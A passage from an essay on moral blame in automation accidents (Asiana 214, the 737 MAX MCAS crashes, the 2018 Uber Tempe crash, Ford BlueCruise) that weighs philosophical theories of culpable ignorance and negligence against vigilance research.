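All three pilots told investigators that they had expected the autothrottle to engage by itself and maintain the selected speed. The 777 does have a "wake-up" feature that engages the autothrottle when the speed has been too low for one second (below 124 knots on this approach), but it does not work when the autothrottle is in HOLD mode.

The crew also came close to restoring automatic speed control by accident. Each pilot has a flight director, which displays steering guidance. If both had been off at the same time, the autothrottle would have gone back to holding 137 knots. Asiana pilots had an informal practice of turning both off for a visual approach and then turning one back on, but this crew never had both off at once.

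Many other 777 pilots misunderstood the autothrottle in the same way. Cox found that Boeing's manual was unclear about the exception, Asiana's training slides left it out, and the simulator demonstration of the wake-up feature never showed it failing to work. The aviation news site FlightGlobal reported that a government test pilot flying the 787, which has a similar autothrottle, told investigators he hadn't understood it either. Four years after the crash, a participant in the board's meeting asked a 777 captain about the feature and got the wrong answer, according to an article published by Informa Markets.

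However, *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015) reports that a ground instructor at Asiana said he had warned the trainee's class about the exception. The instructor had encountered the exception three times himself, but he called it an "anomaly" and admitted that he still didn't understand it, so his warning may not have been clear.

The NTSB's probable cause was that the crew mismanaged the descent, unintentionally switched off automatic speed control, did not monitor the airspeed, and started the go-around too late. The contributing factors it cited included the complexity of the automation, which Boeing's documents and Asiana's training described inadequately, the trainee's poor preparation for visual approaches, the instructor's supervision, non-standard communication, and fatigue. The board recommended that Asiana's pilots do more manual flying and that the Federal Aviation Administration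 (FAA) review how the 777 controls airspeed. One board member, Robert Sumwalt, said he did not think the crew's competence was the issue.

Boeing rejected the criticism of its design and cited more than 55 million safe landings with the system, according to Aviation Week's *Asiana Flight 214*. That record shows that the design very rarely leads to a crash, but not that pilots understand it, since a pilot can misunderstand the HOLD exception for a whole career without ever flying an approach where it matters.

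### Mode confusion

Mode confusion is a false belief about which mode an automated system is in or what that mode will do. The trainee had both kinds. He didn't know that the autothrottle was in HOLD or that HOLD disabled the wake-up feature. Researchers call it an automation surprise when the automation does something its crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. The trainee noticed the first surprise, the unwanted climb, at once. The second, the loss of speed, was much harder to notice because the thrust levers did not move.

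Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied how such confusion arises. They collected pilots' reports of trouble with the flight management system, the computer that guides an airliner along its route, and then observed ten crews in fifteen simulator sessions as they trained on the Boeing 737-300. The crews soon learned the steps for ordinary flights, but even in the last sessions many had trouble tracking mode changes they had not commanded. Some could describe what the autothrottle did on a normal take-off but struggled to apply that knowledge to an aborted one.

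Sarter and Woods blamed weak feedback and incomplete mental models. The information a pilot needs may all be in the cockpit but spread over several displays, so the pilot has to find and combine it while busy. Pilots' mental models, their pictures of how the system works, often left out how one mode affects another. Pilots can usually avoid the parts they don't understand, so they may fly for years without discovering the gap and may overestimate how much they know. This matters for blame because people who don't know they have misunderstood something have little reason to look it up.

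Boeing's research found that trained pilots miss 30 to 40 percent of the mode changes shown on the main flight display, even though a green box briefly highlights each one (AeroSafety World, 2008). If three pilots each had this chance of missing a change, independently of one another, all three would miss the same change between 2.7 percent (0.3³) and 6.4 percent (0.4³) of the time. The chance was probably a good deal higher on flight 214, because the three pilots shared reasons to miss the change. They were all tired, none of them expected it, and the trainee had not called out the mode he selected.

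Avi-Go's *Automation Surprise* cites a survey by the researcher Joris Field in which 145 airline pilots reported an average of two mode confusions a year. This may be an underestimate, because pilots cannot report confusions they never discovered. Avi-Go also cites a 2013 report for the FAA that found automation surprise played a part in 23 percent of accidents. Airline accidents are so rare that nearly all mode confusions must end harmlessly.

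Pilots who are new to an aircraft are especially likely to misunderstand its automation. Rosenkrans mentions a 2012 study in which 60 percent of pilots did not feel comfortable with their aircraft's automation until they had flown the aircraft in service for about three months. The trainee on Asiana 214 had been flying the 777 for less than three weeks.

### MCAS and the 737 MAX crashes

The Asiana crew misunderstood a feature that their manual described badly, while the crew of Lion Air flight 610 had to deal with one that Boeing had not told pilots about. Boeing had given the 737 MAX larger engines, which tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was already high. To counteract this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

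The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that MCAS pushed the nose down when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a single sensor registered a high angle of attack. The pilots could stop it by raising the nose with the trim switches on their control wheels, but if the reading was still high five seconds later, as it was when the sensor was broken, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

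On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a left sensor that read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's control column began to shake, warning of a stall, and his speed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. They corrected it, and it happened again. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which stopped MCAS, although they had no way of knowing why. After they retracted the flaps again, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew did not fully correct the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

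A different crew had flown the same aircraft, with the same fault, on its previous flight. After several unwanted movements, the captain disconnected the electric trim motor using two cutout switches. When he switched the motor back on, the problem returned, so he switched it off again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered that the flight manual describe the repeated nose-down movements and tell pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had this information, which the Lion Air crew had lacked. On 10 March 2019, a sensor failed shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa. The pilots discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them after the second nose-down movement. But the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down, so they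 had to keep pulling hard on the controls to stay level. About 32 seconds before the crash, someone seems to have switched the stabiliser motor back on. MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people aboard died.

### Should the crews have run the procedure?

Koenig and Krisher report in *Safety board* that Boeing said the pilots should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and follow a longstanding procedure. The procedure is for a runaway stabiliser, which is one that moves without anyone commanding it. Pilots hold the column firmly, disengage the autopilot and autothrottle, use the cutout switches and trim by hand. On this argument, pilots did not need to know about MCAS, because the remedy is the same whatever is moving the stabiliser.

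Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS movement in normal flight as a "major" hazard, two grades below "catastrophic". Its safety assessment assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement and act immediately. Federal guidelines allowed four seconds for this, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, but one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

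Boeing's simulator tests were also easier than the real failure. The engineers made the stabiliser move, so the test pilots felt the forces on the column and could see the trim wheel turning. They did not simulate the failed sensor that would trigger MCAS, so the pilots did not have to deal with a shaking column or conflicting speed and altitude readings. In the accidents, the crews had to work out which of several alarming signs mattered most.

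The failure also did not look much like a runaway stabiliser. Boeing expected pilots to recognise "continuous" nose-down movement, but MCAS stopped whenever the pilots used their trim switches and stayed off for five seconds before it could start again. The Lion Air crew may well have thought that each correction had worked.

Boeing's supporters can fairly answer that the Lion Air crew had several minutes, not four seconds, and that the previous crew solved the same problem. The previous crew's success is good evidence that pilots could solve it without knowing about MCAS, but one success does not show how many crews would. If the Lion Air crew had known that MCAS worked only with the flaps retracted, they could also have left the flaps out and flown back.

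The Ethiopian crew apparently did use the cutout switches, but by then the aircraft was flying very fast and the stabiliser was out of position, which can make the hand wheel extremely hard to turn. Critics reply that the crew caused much of this difficulty by leaving the engine thrust high. The NTSB did not settle this dispute. Its chairman said that the report examined Boeing's assumptions and did not analyse the pilots' actions. Whether Boeing in particular is entitled to blame the pilots is a separate question.

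### An earlier knowing wrong

Rosen and Zimmerman have the most lenient theory of culpable ignorance. They think a person is to blame for a lapse only if it traces back to an earlier choice the person knew was wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument. People cannot simply decide what to believe, so blame for not knowing something has to come from an earlier act, such as throwing away a manual unread. Holly Smith calls this a "benighting act". But the person is to blame for that act, like any other, only if they knew at the time that it was wrong, or if they were to blame for not knowing that. In the second case, the blame has to come from a still earlier act, and so on back to something the person did while consciously believing it to be wrong.

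By this test, the Asiana trainee is probably not to blame for misunderstanding the autothrottle. He would be if he had realised he didn't understand it, thought he ought to find out before flying passengers, and then not bothered. A message to a colleague or an admission to investigators could show this. His worry about the visual approach is not enough, because with an instructor beside him on a training flight, he had some reason to think it was all right to go ahead.

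The Lion Air crew would be even harder to blame for not knowing about MCAS, since they could not have learned about it from their manuals. They could be to blame for not recognising a runaway stabiliser only if, for example, one of them had knowingly skipped training in emergency procedures. For the Ethiopian crew, we would need to know whether they had read the FAA's instructions and, if not, whether they had put off reading them while believing it was wrong to do so.

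Rosen doubts we can often get such evidence. From outside, a person who acts against their own judgement looks much the same as one who has talked themselves into thinking the act is all right. So the theory excuses nearly everyone, including people at Boeing and Asiana. An engineer who sincerely thought four seconds was plenty would escape blame just as the pilots do.

The critics who blame the babysitter for forgetting a child's allergy would also take into account what the pilots knew but were not thinking of at the time. By that standard, the Asiana pilots surely knew that they had to watch their speed on an approach. This only slightly strengthens the case for blaming them, because they believed that the autothrottle was controlling the speed and so did not realise that they were failing in their duty.

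### What the pilots could and should have known

George Sher, Randolph Clarke and Fernando Rudy-Hiller require, roughly, only that the person could and should have been aware of what they missed. Sher adds that the failure must come from the attitudes and dispositions that make the person who they are. Clarke judges the lapse by what could be expected of someone with that person's abilities. Rudy-Hiller also requires that the person had a fair opportunity to use those abilities.

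These theories distinguish between two things the Asiana crew didn't know. The first was that the autothrottle was in HOLD and would not re-engage automatically. Given the unclear manual, and how often trained pilots miss mode changes, it would be harsh to say they should have known this. The second was that they were flying too slowly. The day was clear, and the airspeed was on the display in front of them, which every airline pilot can read. According to the investigators quoted by Rosenkrans, the instructor took about 17 seconds to notice the low speed and the trainee at least 24.

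The first mistake explains the second, because a pilot who believes that the autothrottle is maintaining the speed will look at the speed less. That should reduce the blame but not remove it, since one reason pilots monitor the airspeed is that the autothrottle might not be maintaining it. Cox accepted that the crew had been taught to trust the automation, but still found it hard to understand why none of them acted in time.

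The three theories account for fatigue differently. It was half past three in the morning by the crew's body clocks. Sher requires the lapse to be traced to the pilots' lasting dispositions, which is hard to do if tiredness caused it. Clarke would need to say whether to judge the pilots by what they can do when rested or when exhausted. Rudy-Hiller's view can account for fatigue more easily, because a tired and overloaded pilot has less opportunity to notice things and so deserves less blame.

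An experiment could help decide whether the crew should have noticed the low speed. Researchers could put Boeing 777 pilots with the same training in a simulator at the same point on the approach, as tired and busy as the crew were, and count how many noticed the low speed within 28 seconds. If nine in ten did, the crew fell well below what we can expect of pilots. If only three in ten did, the airline was relying on something that most of its pilots could not do. The result would not prove what these pilots were capable of, but it would be much better evidence than our feeling that anyone would have looked.

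Some of the crew's failures did not come from ignorance. If investigators counted the instructor's 17 seconds from when the speed fell below its target, about 11 more passed before he pushed the levers forward. Each pilot thought the other was responsible for starting a go-around, perhaps because the airline's policies were inconsistent. At 500 feet, they continued an approach that their rules required them to abandon. According to the NTSB, crews continue about 97 percent of such approaches, so the decision was normal, but it could still have been careless.

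Under the same theories, whether the Lion Air crew can be blamed depends on whether pilots who had never heard of MCAS could have recognised the need for the cutout switches. The previous crew's success is some evidence that they could. Simulator trials with every warning going off would be far better evidence, but they would require pilots who knew nothing of MCAS, who are now hard to find. Boeing should have run such trials before selling the aircraft. Without that evidence, it seems unfair to blame this crew for failing to find the right procedure.

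The Ethiopian crew had better information and seem to have used it, so it matters less whether they could have known what to do than whether they could have done it. If two pilots of ordinary strength could not turn the wheel at that speed, switching the motor back on may have been a desperate last resort. If slowing down earlier would have let them turn it, we need to know whether they had a fair chance to think of that amid all the alarms.

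### Laziness, arrogance and other avoidable vices

William FitzPatrick takes a position between these theories. He agrees that people are to blame for their ignorance only if they could reasonably have been expected to avoid it, given their abilities and opportunities. But he thinks they can be to blame without having known they were doing wrong, if they stayed ignorant through the voluntary exercise of vices such as laziness, arrogance or a lack of curiosity. On his view, a pilot who never opens the manual because he is sure he knows it all is to blame, even if he never suspects he is doing anything wrong.

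There is a little evidence of this kind against the Asiana trainee. One instructor who had flown with him called him poorly prepared and worried that he was not taking feedback seriously. But another rated him above average, and a third said nothing about him stood out. His reliance on automation is not evidence of laziness, because Asiana told its pilots to use as much automation as possible. To decide, we would want to know how he had prepared for his flights and what he did when something about the aircraft puzzled him.

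Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests such a vice in either 737 MAX crew. Training records might show one, but a poor record alone would not be enough, because it might show that a pilot lacked ability, and FitzPatrick blames people only for ignorance they had the ability to avoid.

Rosen and Zimmerman can object that FitzPatrick has only moved the problem, because he still has to explain why we should blame people for what their arrogance leads them to do if they have never realised that they are arrogant. FitzPatrick answers that we can reasonably expect them to listen, read and check if they are able to and have the chance. That seems right about professionals whose job includes finding out what they don't know, including those outside the cockpit. An instructor at Asiana had seen the autothrottle fail to engage automatically three times, and Cox complained that the airline neither changed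 its manuals nor asked Boeing about it. At Boeing, a test pilot had taken more than eight seconds to react, when the guidelines allowed four. If someone who could have changed the design dismissed that result out of overconfidence, FitzPatrick could blame them even if they sincerely believed that the aircraft was safe. Rosen and Zimmerman could do so only if they found that the person had knowingly done something wrong earlier.

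## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe: can a lapse of attention be negligent?

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the street. The woman supervising the car had not been watching the road. She understood the car well enough, according to investigators, whereas the Asiana and 737 MAX crews partly misunderstood the aircraft they were trying to control. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone deserves blame for failing to pay attention. Blame may also depend on whether a person's attention wandered or she chose to look at something else.

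### The last six seconds

Uber was developing a system that would eventually drive by itself on mapped routes, but during testing the operator had to watch the road at all times, like the driver of a partially automated car. Uber told operators to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and footage from a camera that faced the operator.

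| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 | The radar detects the pedestrian about 107 metres ahead, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
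| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path and holds off braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds, and the system plans to slow down gently |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |

The system never classified the woman walking across the road as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Whenever her classification changed, the software also stopped using its record of where she had been. It therefore kept treating her as a new object that was either standing still or travelling along the next lane.

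By the time the system predicted a collision, the car could avoid it only by braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, the limit Uber had set. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so in an emergency like this it had the system wait one second for the operator to act, without alerting her. If the car could no longer avoid the crash within the limit, the system sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently, but did not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

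Uber had also disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, partly because the radars might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the pedestrian walked, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. Volvo's system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

An attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash too. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, 74 metres from the crash site, and nothing blocked the view. The NTSB calculated that the operator could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend. That estimate looks cautious, because police tests showed that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road. At that rate, it needed about 21 metres to stop from 44 mph, a distance it would otherwise have covered in 1.1 seconds. She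 could therefore have started braking as late as 2.8 seconds after the bend, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up force.

The Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* raises the question of whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. It isn't, but this operator had to do so only because she had spent the previous five seconds looking down.

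### The phone and the operator's account

Before the drive, the operator took her own phone out of a backpack and put it at the bottom of the centre console. Her account streamed a television show continuously from 9.16 to 9.59 p.m., which covers the whole trip, and the crash happened at 9.58. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time, or nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards the console. In the last three minutes, she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. On the same street 23 minutes earlier, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds, and it was only luck that nobody was crossing then.

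She told police that the pedestrian "came out of nowhere", according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). She told the NTSB's investigators that her own phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet, on which operators logged unusual events. The tablet recorded no such use. Her lawyers later argued that she had only been listening to the show and was looking at work messages on her company phone. If so, she had a better reason for looking down, and her employer bears more of the responsibility because it gave her that reason. But she would still have chosen to look away from the road for several seconds at a time.

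The investigators found no sign of fatigue, drugs or poor training. Uber's training had included motorised dummies that acted as pedestrians, and operators said they routinely saw people cross the road outside crosswalks. The operator could also respond quickly when prompted. Nineteen minutes before the crash, she took control three seconds after an alert that the system was disengaging. That alert may have misled her slightly into expecting the car to warn her in time whenever she had to take over.

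She had already completed the route 73 times with the system driving. Those runs may have made her feel safe, but they were weak evidence of safety. If each run independently had a 4 percent chance of a dangerous failure, the chance of 73 runs without one would be 0.96⁷³, or about 5 percent. So even 73 perfect runs could not rule out a failure rate that high with 95 percent confidence. Uber's cars had covered the route about 50,000 times, which is far better evidence that failures were rare. But operators were there to intervene, so those runs show little about how the car would have performed without supervision.

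### What Uber had changed

When the operator started training in 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road while the other recorded events on a laptop. That autumn, Uber introduced the tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including General Motors' Cruise affiliate, used two operators. A second person could have spotted a hazard and would have made it much harder for the operator to watch television on duty.

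Uber also had a camera filming each operator, which could catch phone use, but managers rarely looked at the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. This was a firing offence under Uber's rules, but the company fired only nine and retrained the other nine. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. Uber had recently rewarded her for good performance.

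Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. Five days before the crash, an employee warned executives that several backup drivers did not seem to have been properly vetted or trained, according to Fortune (2018). After the crash, Uber went back to using two operators and installed a camera system that chimes when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds.

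### Probable cause and legal outcomes

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and lack of measures against automation complacency (monitoring a system too little, typically because it rarely fails) as contributing factors, and attributed all three to the company's poor safety culture. It also cited the drug-impaired pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of automated vehicle testing.

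Uber quickly settled with the pedestrian's family. In March 2019, an Arizona county attorney found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Reuters' *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023).

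These two offences involve different states of mind. In Arizona, criminal negligence means failing to perceive a substantial and unjustifiable risk, while endangerment requires recklessness, which means consciously disregarding such a risk. So she pleaded guilty to the offence that requires a worse state of mind, but carries a lighter penalty because it doesn't require a death. People accept plea bargains for many reasons, so her plea is poor evidence of what she was thinking. But whether she deserved blame depends a great deal on whether she failed to notice the risk or ignored it.

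### How long people can keep watching

If almost anyone alone in that car would soon have stopped paying attention, it may be unfair to blame this operator for doing so. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective watching came from laboratory research that began with the psychologist Norman Mackworth's studies of problems faced by wartime radar operators. Mackworth had people watch a pointer move in regular steps around a blank clock face and report its occasional double jumps. In his 1948 results, they missed about 16 percent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about 26 percent in the second. The miss rate rose only slightly over the rest of the two-hour session.

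This decline in detecting rare signals over time is called the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, report that Mackworth could reduce or remove it with a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance, but that urging people to pay more attention had no effect. The decline typically sets in within 20 to 35 minutes, and half of it occurs in the first 15 minutes, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*.

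Later researchers found that the size of the decline depends on the workload. In 1995, Judi See and colleagues combined 42 studies covering 138 experimental conditions. Sensitivity, or how well people can tell signals from other events, fell by an average of 0.71 on a scale that compares the change with the random variation in people's scores. When people had to compare each sight or sound with one they had to remember, the average fall was 0.38 if events came slowly and 0.72 if they came quickly. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* describes a family of theories in which the decline comes from overload, because keeping watch is demanding and stressful.

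Researchers now dispute whether people become less able to detect signals over time. People may instead become more reluctant to report signals they are unsure about, or stop paying attention for short periods. In one experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, participants watched a stream of words and responded to the names of four-legged animals. Some participants also saw the names of other animals, which were easy to mistake for the targets. Their responses to the two kinds of name showed that they became more cautious over time but no less able to tell the two apart. Another team reanalysed a large dataset that had seemed to show a decline in the ability to detect signals, and found evidence of lapses in attention instead. Klein and Feltmate still think it would be wrong to conclude that this ability never declines.

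This matters for blame because someone who can no longer see the signals has a better excuse than someone who has stopped looking for them. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, discuss new experiments in which greater motivation and interest reduced the decline, the mind-wandering that came with it, and people's use of other media during the task, which is close to what happened in Tempe. These results suggest that watchers keep more of their ability than the decline implies. But an operator can't simply decide to find an empty road interesting, and Mackworth's failed encouragement suggests that an employer achieves little just by telling her to concentrate.

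It is also unclear how large the decline is outside the laboratory. Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, studied 360 experts who read the mammograms of more than a million women. The experts did not detect significantly fewer cancers as a session went on, and their overall accuracy improved because they raised fewer false alarms. But a mammogram reader must decide on every image, while the operator of a test car may have nothing to decide for half an hour. Klein and Feltmate warn against applying laboratory results to real situations that differ from the experiments. It would help to know how often sober, rested operators without phones fail to notice a pedestrian after 40 minutes alone in such a car.

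The vigilance decrement does not explain why the operator had her phone there, because the show was streaming before the car reached a public road. Her 26.5-second glance came about a quarter of an hour into the trip, when any decline in vigilance would normally be only half complete. The NTSB called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Complacency may explain why she thought she could get away with it, since the car had driven her safely so many times. But she had put the phone there herself, so the distraction did not simply happen to her, as the NTSB's phrase could suggest.

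### The case against blaming people for lapses

Suppose another operator was in the car that night and had left her phone in a locker at work. Her eyes were on the road, but for five seconds she was thinking about her sister's wedding, and she noticed the pedestrian one second before impact. She never decided to stop paying attention, and she didn't know that she had stopped.

Some philosophers think she deserves no blame. Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan, in *Crime and Culpability* (2009), argue that people deserve blame only for choosing to impose a risk they are aware of and that their reasons don't justify. In one of their examples, parents leave a small child in the bath, intending to come straight back, but their guests arrive, they forget, and the child drowns. The parents may be to blame for leaving the room if they realised it was dangerous. But once they had forgotten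 the child, they could not choose to go back, because nothing in their minds gave them a reason to.

For the same reason, the daydreaming operator could not choose to stop daydreaming. She would first have had to notice that she was daydreaming, and people cannot decide to notice something. Zimmerman would also excuse her, unless the lapse resulted from something she had done knowing it was wrong, such as coming to work after a night without sleep.

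The same philosophers can blame the operator with the phone. She knew she was looking away from a road she was supposed to watch, even though she didn't know a pedestrian was there. Ferzan has argued that a person can be reckless without having a particular harm in mind, as long as they are conscious that what they are doing is dangerous. A driver who thinks "I really shouldn't be doing this" as she reaches for her phone is reckless even if she never pictures anyone stepping into the road.

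We can't be sure that the Tempe operator had any such thought. Uber had gone over the phone ban in her first week of training, and her statement that her phone was in her purse suggests she knew it shouldn't have been out. But after looking down hundreds of times without incident, she may have stopped thinking of it as dangerous. Alexander and Ferzan also consider how large she believed the risk was, so if she sincerely thought it was tiny, they would have to blame her much less than most people would. This is a serious weakness in their view, because it means drivers can become less blameworthy by getting used to dangerous habits.

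### Abilities that people fail to use

In *Omissions* (2014), Randolph Clarke defends blame for some lapses. In his example, he has promised to buy milk on the way home, but he is thinking about his work and drives past the shop. He doesn't choose to forget, but he is able to remember such things, nothing unusual prevents him from remembering, and he falls short of what we can expect of someone with his abilities. Clarke thinks this can be enough for blame.

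Alexander and Ferzan could object that Clarke was unable to remember at that moment, given what was in his mind. But people often have abilities they fail to use. A good pianist who plays a wrong note in an easy piece hasn't lost the ability to play it. Likewise, the daydreaming operator was able to notice pedestrians and would have noticed this one on most nights. If her sensitivity had fallen so far that she could no longer make out a dark figure, Clarke would lose his reason for blaming her. The recent evidence for lapses rather than lost sensitivity therefore strengthens his case for blaming her.

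It still seems odd to say that she had control over something she did not know was happening. Samuel Murray and Manuel Vargas try to explain how such control is possible in *Vigilance and Control* (2020). They use "vigilance" more broadly than Mackworth did, to mean the capacity to keep one's commitments ready so that they come to mind when needed. A parent who talks to a friend at a playground but looks up at every cry is exercising this capacity. They treat it as a form of self-control, even though it works mostly without conscious decisions. On their view, people are to blame for an oversight if they were less vigilant than the situation required.

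This seems right about the parent at the playground, who would be much less vigilant in an empty garden and is expected to know the difference. It fits the supervisor of automation less well. Ordinary vigilance depends on cues, such as a child's cry or the sight of the shop where you meant to buy milk. The test car gave the operator hardly any cues, and Uber had removed one of the best, a colleague in the next seat. Murray and Vargas can reply that she still has some control over her attention. She can keep her hands over the wheel as Uber told her to, name hazards under her breath, or take a break when she notices herself drifting. Their case for blaming her is stronger if she did none of these things than if she did them all and drifted anyway.

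In *No Excuses* (2015), Santiago Amaya and John Doris focus instead on performance mistakes, in which a person with good values, good intentions and the necessary skill fails to do what they meant to do. They argue that it often seems reasonable to hold people responsible for such mistakes, which reveal no moral defect but also have no standard excuse. This describes the daydreaming operator well, since she may care about pedestrians as much as anyone, and nobody forced or deceived her.

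But Amaya and Doris's argument relies heavily on our reactions to such cases, and these reactions combine several different judgments. We expect the daydreaming operator to be horrified, to apologise, and to accept retraining or another job. These expectations make sense because she had a duty to watch the road and someone died when she failed to do so, but they don't show that she deserves resentment or punishment. If we blame her for the lapse itself, we should blame her much less than we would blame someone who chose to look away, because she was trying to do her job and had no moment at which she could have decided to do otherwise.

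Not all of the operator's glances at her phone were deliberate, since a moving picture attracts the eye and looking down becomes a habit. But she decided to put the phone where she could see it, and every time she looked up she had another chance to put it away. So it is a little misleading to ask whether her lapse of attention was negligent. If she realised that she was putting people at risk, she was reckless. If she had stopped realising it, she was negligent, and the theories that accept blame for negligence would blame her heavily because she could so easily have avoided the risk.

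### Is it fair to expect what most people can't do?

People have trouble watching a nearly perfect machine for hours, and the NTSB wrote that they are consistently "very poor at this task". A defender of either operator might argue that a standard most people can't meet is unfair. That argument is more plausible if it is about people who have been selected and trained for the work and are trying to do it well. Most people can't land an airliner, but it is still fair to blame an airline pilot for landing badly through carelessness, because pilots train for the job and agree to do it.

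What these people can do also depends on the period we consider. Suppose that a conscientious operator's mind drifts for five seconds at random moments, once every 20 minutes on average. If the number of drifts follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for such events, her chance of getting through an hour without any is e⁻³, or about 5 percent. She would therefore break a rule against ever drifting in about 95 hours out of 100, even though she drifts for only about 15 seconds an hour and pays attention more than 99 percent of the time.

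The operator's employer can say that she was able to watch the road at almost any moment, including when the pedestrian appeared, and she can reply that she was bound to drift sooner or later and couldn't choose when. Both are right, so it's a mistake to argue about whether she "could" have paid attention without saying for how long. Her reply seems to matter more for blame. If an operator does everything we can reasonably ask and still drifts now and then, it is unfair to blame her much for drifting once when somebody was crossing. An operator who drifts for ten minutes in every hour has a much weaker excuse, unless nearly everyone in that job does the same.

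Alexander and Ferzan have a deeper objection to any standard of this sort. Courts usually ask what a reasonable person would have done in the defendant's position. A person with all of the operator's thoughts at the time would do exactly what the operator did, while a person who knew everything would never hit anyone. Alexander and Ferzan think that any choice between these extremes is arbitrary. But we have a good reason to give the reasonable person the operator's limits, such as normal human eyesight and a mind that sometimes wanders, and to leave out failures that the operator could have avoided with reasonable effort. Limits and avoidable failures will often be hard to tell apart, but vigilance research can help.

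None of this does much to excuse the operator with the phone, because the rule she broke didn't require perfect attention for an hour. She only had to leave her phone in her bag, which nearly everyone can do. Uber caught 18 operators breaking the same rule and probably missed others, but that doesn't show they were unable to follow it, just as widespread speeding doesn't show that drivers are unable to slow down. Boredom does make a phone more tempting, and she was alone at night on a route she had driven dozens of times. That is a reason to blame her somewhat less than someone who watched television on a busy afternoon while a colleague asked them to stop.

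Uber had removed the second operator, and being alone made it harder for her to keep watching the road. Uber also made her mistake far more likely to be fatal by disabling Volvo's braking system, but this doesn't excuse the mistake, because her training had covered the automated driving system's limitations and she knew that her job was to step in when it failed. Uber also deserves blame for relying on one person's attention without checking whether that person was watching the road. Managers could have found out how often operators looked away by watching a sample of the film Uber had of them at work.

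## Two Ford BlueCruise crashes: tracing blame back to earlier choices

Less than an hour before the crash in Tempe, the Uber operator put her phone where she could see it. The owner of a car with partial automation may instead lose the habit of watching the road over months in which the car almost never needs help. If such a driver can no longer prevent a lapse when it happens, tracing justifies blaming them only if an earlier choice led to it. Two crashes in early 2024 show where tracing works and where it is harder to apply.

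The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes. In each, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary car at more than 70 mph with BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system, in hands-free mode. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered away.

### San Antonio

On the night of 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving home to Houston on Interstate 10 when his Ford hit a Honda stopped in the middle lane in San Antonio. The Honda's driver died. His blood alcohol level was about four times the Texas legal limit, which may be why he had stopped there. Police checked the Ford driver at the scene and saw no signs of intoxication.

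The road was straight and lit. At 74.7 mph, the Ford driver had a clear line of sight to the Honda for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds. A woman driving some way ahead of him had seen the Honda and changed lanes. He was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. He told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

The car's driver monitoring system used a camera on the steering column to track his eyes and head and check whether he was looking at the road. When a driver had looked away for five seconds straight, the system displayed a warning, usually with a chime. If the driver was looking at the instrument panel, the chime came three seconds later. Further warnings became more urgent, and finally the car braked. But a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the five-second count.

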